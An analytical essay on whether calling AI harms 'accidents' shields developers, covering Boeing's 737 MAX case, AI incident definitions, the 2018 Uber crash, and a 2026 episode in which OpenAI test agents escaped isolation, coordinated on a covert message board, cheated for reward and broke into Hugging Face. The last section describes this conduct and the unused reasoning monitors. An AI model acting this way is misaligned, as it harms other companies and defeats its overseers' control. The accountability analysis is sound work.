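Shah cited the Boeing 737 MAX to show that people readily blame a company for accidents. The two crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, were accidents under Annex 13, and public authorities blamed Boeing too. In 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading regulators about a flight-control system linked to both crashes. The department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

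The families of the dead challenged that agreement. They persuaded the court that the 346 people on board were victims of the alleged crime, as their lawyer, Paul Cassell, recounts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). They argued that if Boeing had told the regulator the truth, pilots would have received training that prevented both crashes. Judge Reed O'Connor said in 2023 that Boeing's offence "may properly be considered the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history".

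In January 2024 a panel came off another 737 MAX in flight, and that May the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Boeing would instead pay a $243.6 million fine, put $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families, and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, according to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

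O'Connor dismissed the charge that November. He thought the deal failed to secure the necessary accountability but said he had no authority to reject it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on March 31, 2026, and refused in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*), so the prosecution ended without a conviction. Civil claims continued, and by August the family of a former United Nations executive was preparing to seek damages from a third federal jury in Illinois (Law360, *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*).

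The families have reason to think Boeing was punished too lightly, but nothing suggests that the word "accident" helped it. Prosecutors said a jury might acquit Boeing, and the judges said the law limited their power to review the prosecutors' decision. Neither reason depends on what anyone called the crashes. This is weak evidence against the claim that the word weakens remedies, because 346 deaths and evidence of deceit would have attracted prosecutors' attention under any name.

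An AI developer is less certain to face a charge like the one against Boeing. Prosecutors charged Boeing with misleading a regulator, not with designing a dangerous aircraft. Boeing had to explain its software to the Federal Aviation Administration because the agency had to approve the aircraft. A developer that can release a chatbot without anyone's approval has fewer occasions to commit that kind of fraud. Aviation investigators can leave blame out of an "accident" report partly because other institutions have the power to look for fault.

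### Incidents, hazards and critical safety incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, considered the term "accident" but chose "incident" instead. Sean McGregor, who directs the organisation behind the database, explained why in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk to a US government workshop (McGregor, 2026). He said that "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" would not cover intended harms, "hazards" did not sound like events, and "misuse" and "crashes" were too specific. "Incidents" could cover both a deepfake fraud and a self-driving car crash. He did not give the risk of excusing developers as a reason.

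Governments and international bodies have mostly made the same choice. The table compares their terms with the aviation term and shows whether each definition takes account of intent, foreseeability or fault.

| Term | Operative words | Intent | Foreseeability | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident (ICAO) | Someone is "fatally or seriously injured", or the aircraft is badly damaged or missing | Only to exclude some injuries | No | No |
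| Incident (OECD) | An AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm | No | No | No |
| Hazard (OECD) | An AI system "could plausibly lead to" harm | No | Only whether harm is plausible | No |
| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | An "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to death or another listed harm | No | No | No |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse (EU AI Act) | Use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" | No | Yes | No |
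| Critical safety incident (California's SB 53) | Four kinds of event, including "loss of control" of a model that causes death or injury | Only in part, as with unauthorised access | For two of the four kinds | No |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents and hazards. Its definition of an incident covers both deliberate and accidental harm. According to the website Globaia, the "use" of an AI system includes misuse, whether intentional or not.

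An entry from April 2026 shows how the hazard test works. A trade group had warned that criminals could use Mythos, a model from the developer Anthropic, to break into a database of US share trading. OECD's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Raises Security Concerns for US Financial Database* (2026) classifies this as a hazard on the grounds that misuse could plausibly lead to identity theft and financial instability. This is a judgment about what might happen, not what Anthropic should have anticipated. But because the entry is dated, Anthropic would find it harder to argue, if someone later carried out such a theft, that nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm.

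Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that "did or could have caused harm" as incidents, including near misses that the OECD would call hazards. The word "incident" doesn't imply that no one was to blame, but readers can't always tell from it whether anyone was harmed.

The EU AI Act treats foreseeability separately from incident reporting. A company that sells a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it establishes that the system caused the harm, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. This duty doesn't depend on a finding that the company was careless. Before any incident, the company must also assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning the ways people are likely to use the system outside its intended purpose. Under the Act, a customer's misuse can therefore also be something the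 developer should have planned for.

SB 53, a California law about the most advanced AI models, makes foreseeability part of two of its four kinds of critical safety incident. Both depend on "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in certain ways. The first is harm that results when such a risk comes about. The second is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, a developer that reports either kind of incident accepts that the risk was foreseeable. The other two kinds, which cover deaths and injuries from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to one, do not require a foreseeable risk. On the state's reporting form, developers must give the date,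 a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but they do not have to state which precautions they took.

### Sorting incidents by intention

Researchers have tried to find out more by classifying incidents themselves. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified six ways in which AI leads to harm, working from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database. Three are intentional:

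- Harm by design, when developers build a system for a harmful purpose.
- Misuse, when users turn a system to harm against its developers' intentions.
- Attacks on AI systems, when someone interferes with a system and harm results.

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and bias.
- Failures of human oversight, when people do not catch or correct what the system does.
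- Integration harm, when a working system has bad side effects in the place where someone has deployed it.

CSET had not chosen the original cases at random, so Hoffmann tested the scheme on a random sample of 200. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. In 48 cases, Hoffmann could not tell whether the harm was by design or from misuse, because outsiders rarely know which model someone used or what its developer built it for. The records of those cases therefore don't show whether the developer intended the harm.

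Hoffmann acknowledges that many harms lie between the clearly intended and the truly unforeseeable, including those that result from negligence or from "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm". Placing them under the right heading would require knowing how companies made their decisions, which is generally not public, so Hoffmann presumed that borderline harms were unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. That is reasonable if "unintentional" means only that nobody wanted the harm. But a reader who takes it to mean that nobody was at fault will make the same mistake that critics say people make when they hear "accident".

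Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should receive. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and produced wrong results for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Despite continuing complaints, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit made them inspect the software. Hoffmann lists this case as an AI failure, a category that would also include an error no reasonable test could have caught. Hoffmann writes that such failures show that testing methods are not yet good enough, that companies are not using them properly, or both. The developer may be blameless if the methods are inadequate, but was probably negligent if it didn't use them.

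The name of a category can also draw attention to the wrong party. Hoffmann classifies many crashes of partly automated cars as failures of human oversight, because drivers stopped paying attention. Someone who saw only the category would probably blame the driver. But the US road-safety regulator attributed that inattention partly to manufacturers' design choices, and found many crashes in which the car had returned control to the driver less than a second before impact. Hoffmann reports these findings and recommends better design.

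Most incidents in Hoffmann's sample came from unintentional mechanisms, whereas MIT's incident tracker, which uses a language model to classify reports, marks about half as intentional. Deepfake video, the tracker's largest category by purpose, may partly explain the difference, as may Hoffmann's presumption about borderline cases. Both projects rely on databases of events that journalists chose to cover, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often AI harm is deliberate.

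### A codebook that leaves foreseeability to lawyers

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, worked on a much larger scale. They combined three public databases into a list of 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026 and had Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, label each one according to written instructions. On a test set of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's. (The score was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.)

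One of the labels separates intended use from misuse. The model had to state what the provider offered the system for, then decide whether the harm came from using it for that purpose. Harm from errors, bias or bad design counts as intended use if the person was using the system normally. For misuse, the model also recorded whether the organisation deploying the system, a user or an outsider was responsible. But its instructions were not to judge whether the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, "which is a legal question".

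That instruction was sensible, since a language model reading news articles cannot determine what a company should have anticipated. But it also means that "misuse" covers cases in which the developer's responsibility is quite different. The label applies both when thousands of people use an image generator to make fake nudes of classmates, as anyone could have predicted, and when one ingenious criminal finds a use that no expert had imagined.

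Allmendinger and colleagues publish this label with their data but report no total for it. Their nearest figure is for a broader category, malicious actors and misuse, which accounts for 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents, or 43%. Of those, 1,706 have no named provider or deployer of the AI system in the records. Nobody can assess whether a developer took reasonable care if the record does not identify the developer.

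The study's main purpose was to compare incidents with companies' warnings to investors. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Of the 9,001 incidents, 1,901 involved a listed company that had filed reports both before and after the event. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted risks into 24 types and checked whether the company had disclosed the relevant type:

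| Company's disclosure of the risk type | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Neither before nor after the incident | 950 |
| Both before and after | 845 |
| Only after | 99 |
| Only before | 7 |

These results are useful evidence about foreseeability, although the researchers did not set out to judge it. In 852 cases, or 45%, the company had already told investors about that general type of risk. Tesla had done so for 93% of its incidents, and it evidently did not use "accidents" to mean unforeseeable events. In a February 2021 filing, before a Tesla on Autopilot hit five police officers, the company wrote that it expected its vehicles to be involved in "accidents resulting in death or personal injury".

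A warning to investors doesn't prove that a company was careless. Tesla could have foreseen crashes and taken every reasonable precaution against them, and many other warnings were as vague as Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed". The absence of a warning proves even less. By their next report, companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that harms to society rarely cost the company money, so it has little reason to mention them to investors even if it foresees them.

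### Recording who could have prevented the harm

In December 2018 a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. News reports said officials had named a robot as the cause of the "accident". Allmendinger and colleagues' data list the same event as an incident of the type "lack of capability or robustness", with Amazon as the organisation using the machine and its maker as "unknown". This label describes the failure more precisely than "accident", but it doesn't include who designed the machine, whether anyone had tested it around pressurised cans, or who decided to store the cans within its reach. An investigator would need those facts to work out who could have prevented the injuries.

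Someone with access to the company has to collect such facts, and companies have little reason to volunteer them. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents in their filings. McGregor told the workshop that companies need to catalogue accidents and malfunctions to improve their products, but the same information can be used against them in product liability cases. He thought this made unintentional harm a politically harder subject than security, where companies already cooperate.

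Aviation dealt with that conflict by protecting what people tell investigators, publishing the causes of accidents, and leaving courts and regulators to decide fault. AI reporting has so far copied only parts of this approach. Allmendinger and colleagues point out, for example, that the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. An injured person may therefore never see the report that would help show whether the developer was at fault, whatever the authorities call the event.

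## The 2018 Uber crash: who was blamed when a test car killed a pedestrian

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing the car on public roads, and its employee Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. Herzberg was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The fullest account of her death is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators used the car's sensor data and video of Vasquez to reconstruct the last six seconds before the collision in detail.

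### What the car detected, and why it did not brake

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. To avoid her, it also had to identify her and predict her path. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and kept switching between those two and bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

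The software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second while the software checked that the hazard was real or the operator took over. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The car did not alert Vasquez when the delay began. After the delay, the car was supposed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and by then it could not. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

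The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 of 20 versions and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research organisation that restaged the crash with a dummy also found that the standard car avoided it or slowed considerably.

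Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the collision.

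The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of safeguards against operators becoming complacent. It attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

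### Where Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account differs

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used this crash to show how incentives cause harm, but they wrote nine months before the board's final report. They said the car detected Herzberg early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars.

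This differs from the board's account in three ways. It mentions only one emergency braking system, but Uber had restricted its own and switched off Volvo's. It plays down the failure of perception, although the software misjudged what it had detected for more than four seconds. It also gives a commercial motive, whereas the board says Uber restricted its own braking because of false alarms and switched off Volvo's because of radar interference and conflicting commands. The board's preliminary report, which was already available, was less specific. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* summarises it as saying that Uber had disabled emergency braking to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". A company might want to avoid such behaviour because it is dangerous, because it looks bad, or both.

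The evidence of commercial pressure comes mainly from a 2018 investigation by Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal emails. Managers of Uber's self-driving unit feared that Dara Khosrowshahi, who had become chief executive in 2017, would close it. They planned to take him on a demonstration ride around April 2018. In November 2017 a product manager set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a separate public demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard.

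The engineers' email gave safety as the reason, although the timing is suggestive. They argued that sudden manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. An employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Matousek and Bort were cautious, writing in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that a wish to impress Khosrowshahi had motivated the decision "in part". According to Business Insider, Khosrowshahi and the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, both played the story down when later asked about it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore repeated a plausible interpretation of the engineers' motives as if it were established.

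### Four descriptions of one death

People have described Herzberg's death in at least four ways, and each description suggests a different remedy.

| Description | Main evidence | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Perception failure | The software never recognised a pedestrian or predicted her path | Better software, and more testing away from public roads |
| Inattentive operator | Vasquez was looking down for five of the last six seconds | Punishment, better training, or cameras that detect wandering attention |
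| Negligent company | Uber relied on one poorly supervised operator to make up for the software's faults | A safety department, a second operator, and regulators who review test plans |
| Pressure to impress a new chief executive | Employees described a planned demonstration ride and bonuses for reaching milestones quickly | Different targets and bonuses, and safety staff who are independent of the developers |

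All four accounts can be true at once, and Uber adopted remedies for each after the crash. It changed the software to remember an object's earlier positions and to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. It returned to two operators per car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It created a separate safety department and, according to a spokesperson, ended the milestone bonuses.

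The case that Uber was negligent depends on what it could have anticipated. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for such encounters, but its software made no allowance for them. Raji and Dobbe's argument that companies should expect unfinished cars to fail on public roads therefore fits this case well.

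Uber also knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors rarely checked recordings from the cameras facing operators, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the crew of each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A second person might have noticed Herzberg, or at least discouraged the operator from watching television. Uber treated a predictable weakness as personal misconduct when it disciplined individuals for repeated phone use while removing the colleague beside them.

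Executives had received at least one warning. According to *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018), Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber, emailed them about frequent accidents involving the cars. Miller also wrote that several backup drivers did not seem to have been "properly vetted or trained". Fortune (2018) dated the email to five days before Herzberg's death. The warning brings the company closer to recklessness, but five days is a short time to act. The board's figures also make the accidents sound less alarming, since another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode.

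Some precautions turned out to be feasible. Uber changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's brakes could stay on, and it removed the one-second delay without reporting more false alarms. However, by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, so this does not prove that it could safely have removed the delay at 45.

### Who answered for it in law

Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. The settlement compensated the family without a trial, where a court could have examined Uber's conduct.

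The criminal case went first to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of a neighbouring county, because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, but she recommended that an expert analyse the video to establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", and she returned the case to the local office.

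Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, ten months after the board published its criticisms of Uber. According to Streetsblog (2020), street-safety advocates objected that the charge left out her employer, the vehicle's maker and the designer of a dangerous road.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence could become a misdemeanour if she completes the probation, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber shared the blame for putting her in the car alone. "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen," he said. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

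Her lawyers also disputed what she had been looking at, saying she was reading a work messaging program on her company phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, her employer's software was part of the distraction. But she had earlier told the board's investigators that she was using the car's tablet, and its data showed that she was not. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between these accounts.

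### The moral crumple zone

The only person a court convicted was the safety operator behind the wheel. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology.

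Byrnes had cited Three Mile Island to show that an inquiry into an "accident" can assign blame. Elish, who uses it as a main example, focuses on who was blamed. The commission wrote early in its report that "human failures" had turned a minor incident into a major accident, and newspapers also concentrated on the operators. Yet the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. An inquiry can therefore assign blame but direct too much of it at the people with the least power to change the system.

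Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the backup driver, Vasquez, were possible. Uber employees told Business Insider that colleagues blamed Vasquez and Herzberg, the pedestrian, even though "we all knew Perception was broken". Uber had restricted the software's emergency braking on the assumption that the backup driver would step in. Research reviewed by the National Transportation Safety Board shows that people are very poor at watching for failures in automated systems, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

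Vasquez had more control than the idea allows for, though. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but she would have had a few seconds if she had been watching. Staying alert through hours of uneventful driving is much harder than reacting to something in plain view, but the show was already streaming before she reached a public road that night. The board called her behaviour deliberate and typical of automation complacency. She deserved some of the blame, so the better complaint is that nobody else at Uber was held criminally responsible.

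Even that complaint needs qualifying, because Elish was writing about how the public perceives blame, not about legal liability. Prosecutors may find it harder to prove a crime by a company than by a driver who was filmed, though Polk didn't say in the letter whether that was the difficulty. Uber also faced some consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state, and when Uber resumed testing nine months later, it limited itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

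Elish also suggests that moral crumple zones tend to form immediately after a highly publicised event, before anyone has investigated it. This supports Amy Cohen's case for neutral language in early reports. But in Tempe, prosecutors charged Vasquez even after the board's full investigation had explained how Uber's decisions contributed to the crash.

### Whether to call it an accident

The board published its findings as a "Highway Accident Report", and its rules, like those for aviation, forbid it to assign fault. It still concluded that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of its software's limitations. The word "anticipated" contradicts any suggestion of unforeseeable bad luck. In the letter that cleared the company of criminal liability, Polk called the event a "collision" and a "matter" and never used the word "accident".

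The harshest official criticism of Uber came from an inquiry that called the crash an accident, while the most lenient official decision did not use that label. An inquiry into an "accident" can therefore examine a developer's choices. But the case doesn't show that the word had no effect, because nobody knows how the police, the press or prosecutors would have acted if everyone had used another term. Most people who judge an AI harm also have far less evidence than the board had.

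The category has one consequence under federal law, which is that nobody may use a board report "related to an accident" as evidence in a civil action for damages over the same event. Herzberg's family had settled long before the final report, so the rule did not affect them, but it could keep other victims from using the most useful account of a developer's failings in court. The rule helps keep safety investigations separate from blame, and renaming the reports would not change it.

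*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* said that the crash could be "well-described as an 'accident risk'", because the engineers had shown some incompetence as well as responding to bad incentives. Krueger replied in a comment that it was not appropriate to call the crash simply an accident, since the engineers must have realised that disabling the brake would probably make the cars less safe. The author largely agreed. He answered that he had not meant it was only an accident, and that he would now write that it "can partly be described as an accident". He had also come to think that sorting harms into accidents, misuse and structural risks was mostly a source of confusion.

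The two men disagreed more about the word "accident" than about who was to blame. The post used it because the engineers had been incompetent, which is a criticism of them, while Krueger thought the word excused them. Both relied on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, in which the engineers disabled the brake to make the car look good. The engineers' email suggests that they may have thought hard braking was the greater danger. If they believed that, they may have been negligent, but they were not knowingly trading safety for appearances.

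## The 2026 OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face: competing descriptions of one event

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a language model that can use software tools and take many steps without a person approving each one.) Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, so it was an accident in the sense that no person intended it, but hardly anyone called it one. OpenAI said its models had been misaligned, journalists said they had gone rogue, and the attorney general of California called the attack foreseeable. Critics say the word "accident" excuses developers, and this case can help show whether people make the same excuse in other words.

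### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. In a technical report of August 26, OpenAI said it had disabled some safeguards so the test would show the models' full ability, and had relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet. The agents got around the isolation and also turned a shared software service into a message board, which they used to exchange findings when they should have been working separately. Some looked online for material that would help them pass the test, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used the credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems and copy private data and code.

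Two models took part. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the version OpenAI sells. The other, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage.

| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Let the work continue |
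| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5–6 | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
| July 7 | The leaders handling the outage had not grasped that the message board existed or why it mattered | Resumed the tests |
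| July 10–13 | Nobody had noticed the intrusion into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led staff to evidence that matched Hugging Face's | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |
| July 23–29 | The investigation continued | Shut down the research models by July 23, stopped training the main one on July 25, and shut down a last overlooked version on July 29 |

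OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes these events as a 64-day sequence of operational failures. The sequence is real, but the 64-day figure is a little unfair because it runs to July 29, when OpenAI found the overlooked version, nine days after staff had stopped the test itself. The paper also lists under June 27 that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages. That count seems to come from an outside review that covered only July 7 to 13, so it probably describes the board that agents rebuilt on July 8. The staff who let the test continue in June may have seen something much smaller.

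The decision to restart the tests on July 7 is harder to excuse. By then agents had reached the internet without permission and had taken over a service inside OpenAI by exploiting a flaw that the service's maker did not know about. OpenAI had reported the flaw to the maker on July 6, but the people who restarted the tests apparently did not know everything their colleagues knew. Perhaps no employee, judged by what that employee had seen, consciously risked an attack on another company, but together OpenAI's employees had seen most of the warning the company needed. A company is also at fault if it has no reliable way to pass such a warning between teams.

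OpenAI accepts some of this, but its wording differed between two documents published on the same day. Its technical report said that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which means only that a faster response was possible. Its blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), said "should have triggered", which admits that staff fell short. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes the weaker version but treats it as an admission that OpenAI should have spotted the problem sooner.

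The mention of hindsight is reasonable for May, when a few odd messages may not have looked dangerous, but less convincing for July 5, when responders had evidence of a takeover.

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported for The New York Times, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, that two employees had emailed top executives months before the intrusion. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. According to DT Next's longer reprint, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security followed.

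The executives' answer resembles that of the reckless managers in the earlier chatbot example. The executives also had far longer to act than Uber's did. But the employees spoke anonymously, and the emails may have concerned other tests, since OpenAI had no release deadline for the model that did most of the damage. An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company takes all security concerns seriously.

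### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI disclosed its role to Hugging Face on the day the evidence matched and to the public a day later. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to review how the agents had behaved. It wrote in the blog post that the incident "should never have occurred". It paused part of the training of models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and moved staff to security and safety work.

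OpenAI also changed its rules for responding to alerts. For the most severe ones, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might have stopped the test on June 27, because the responders had confirmed that the alert was real.

OpenAI blamed the agents' behavior on "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The test contained tasks that may have been impossible, the agents kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned work. Many of them looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

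Each part of that explanation was known before July. ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It had also known for a decade that AI systems cheat when cheating earns a reward. Its blog post includes an old example from OpenAI's own work, a program that learned to circle a boat-racing course collecting points instead of finishing the race.

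So at most the combination was unexpected. That is a weak excuse if foreseeability only requires predicting the general kind of harm. Even without predicting a message board, a developer could foresee that persistent models skilled at hacking might hack something outside the test.

The better defence is that OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about and so no engineer could have blocked. But ExploitGym tests whether models can find and use weaknesses in software, so OpenAI had a special reason not to rely on the environment being free of them.

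OpenAI could have taken a second precaution by monitoring the tests. It already used automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble on many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not use them on these tests. According to OpenAI, the monitoring it runs now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may overstate what the monitors would have caught at the time, because OpenAI had improved them with what it learned from the incident. Even so, disabling the safeguards that block hacking served the purpose of the test, but leaving the monitors off did not, because a model can be just as capable when monitored.

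### Whether "rogue" and "misaligned" have replaced "accident"

The programmer Simon Willison was one of the few people who called the event an accident, writing in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) of OpenAI's "accidental cyberattack". The phrase makes sense, even though attacks are deliberate, because the agents were trying to get into Hugging Face and OpenAI was not.

OpenAI made the same claim in other words. Its technical report describes the models' actions as "unintended" and the circumstances as "unexpected". "Accident" can convey both, and together they are close to the 2016 definition of an AI accident. The phrase "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" suggests bad luck more plainly than "accident" does, so anyone who objects to "accident" on that ground has at least as much reason to object to the phrase.

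OpenAI also described the incident as "unprecedented", in a spokesperson's statement quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). A first occurrence can be predictable, but the word could suggest that nobody could have seen it coming. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, used the same word to demand more from OpenAI. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* quotes him as saying that an unprecedented event "deserves an unprecedented response". He wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences.

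OpenAI's blog post calls the intrusion a "warning shot", but a warning shot normally misses, and this one hit another company. The post also describes it as a warning "for us and for the world", which presents OpenAI as a recipient of the warning even though its own models carried out the intrusion. However, by accepting the warning, OpenAI makes it harder to claim that it had none if a similar incident happens again.

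"Misaligned" is a technical term for an AI system that pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developers did not want. The term can make the developer sound like the victim, much as Google DeepMind's scheme does by defining misalignment as bad intent in the system. But a model becomes misaligned while somebody is training it. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward.

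Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a research nonprofit, told the Times that OpenAI had "sloppy model training practices" as well as bad security. He explains the event in terms of misalignment, and he blames the company more than he would if he cited only the security failures.

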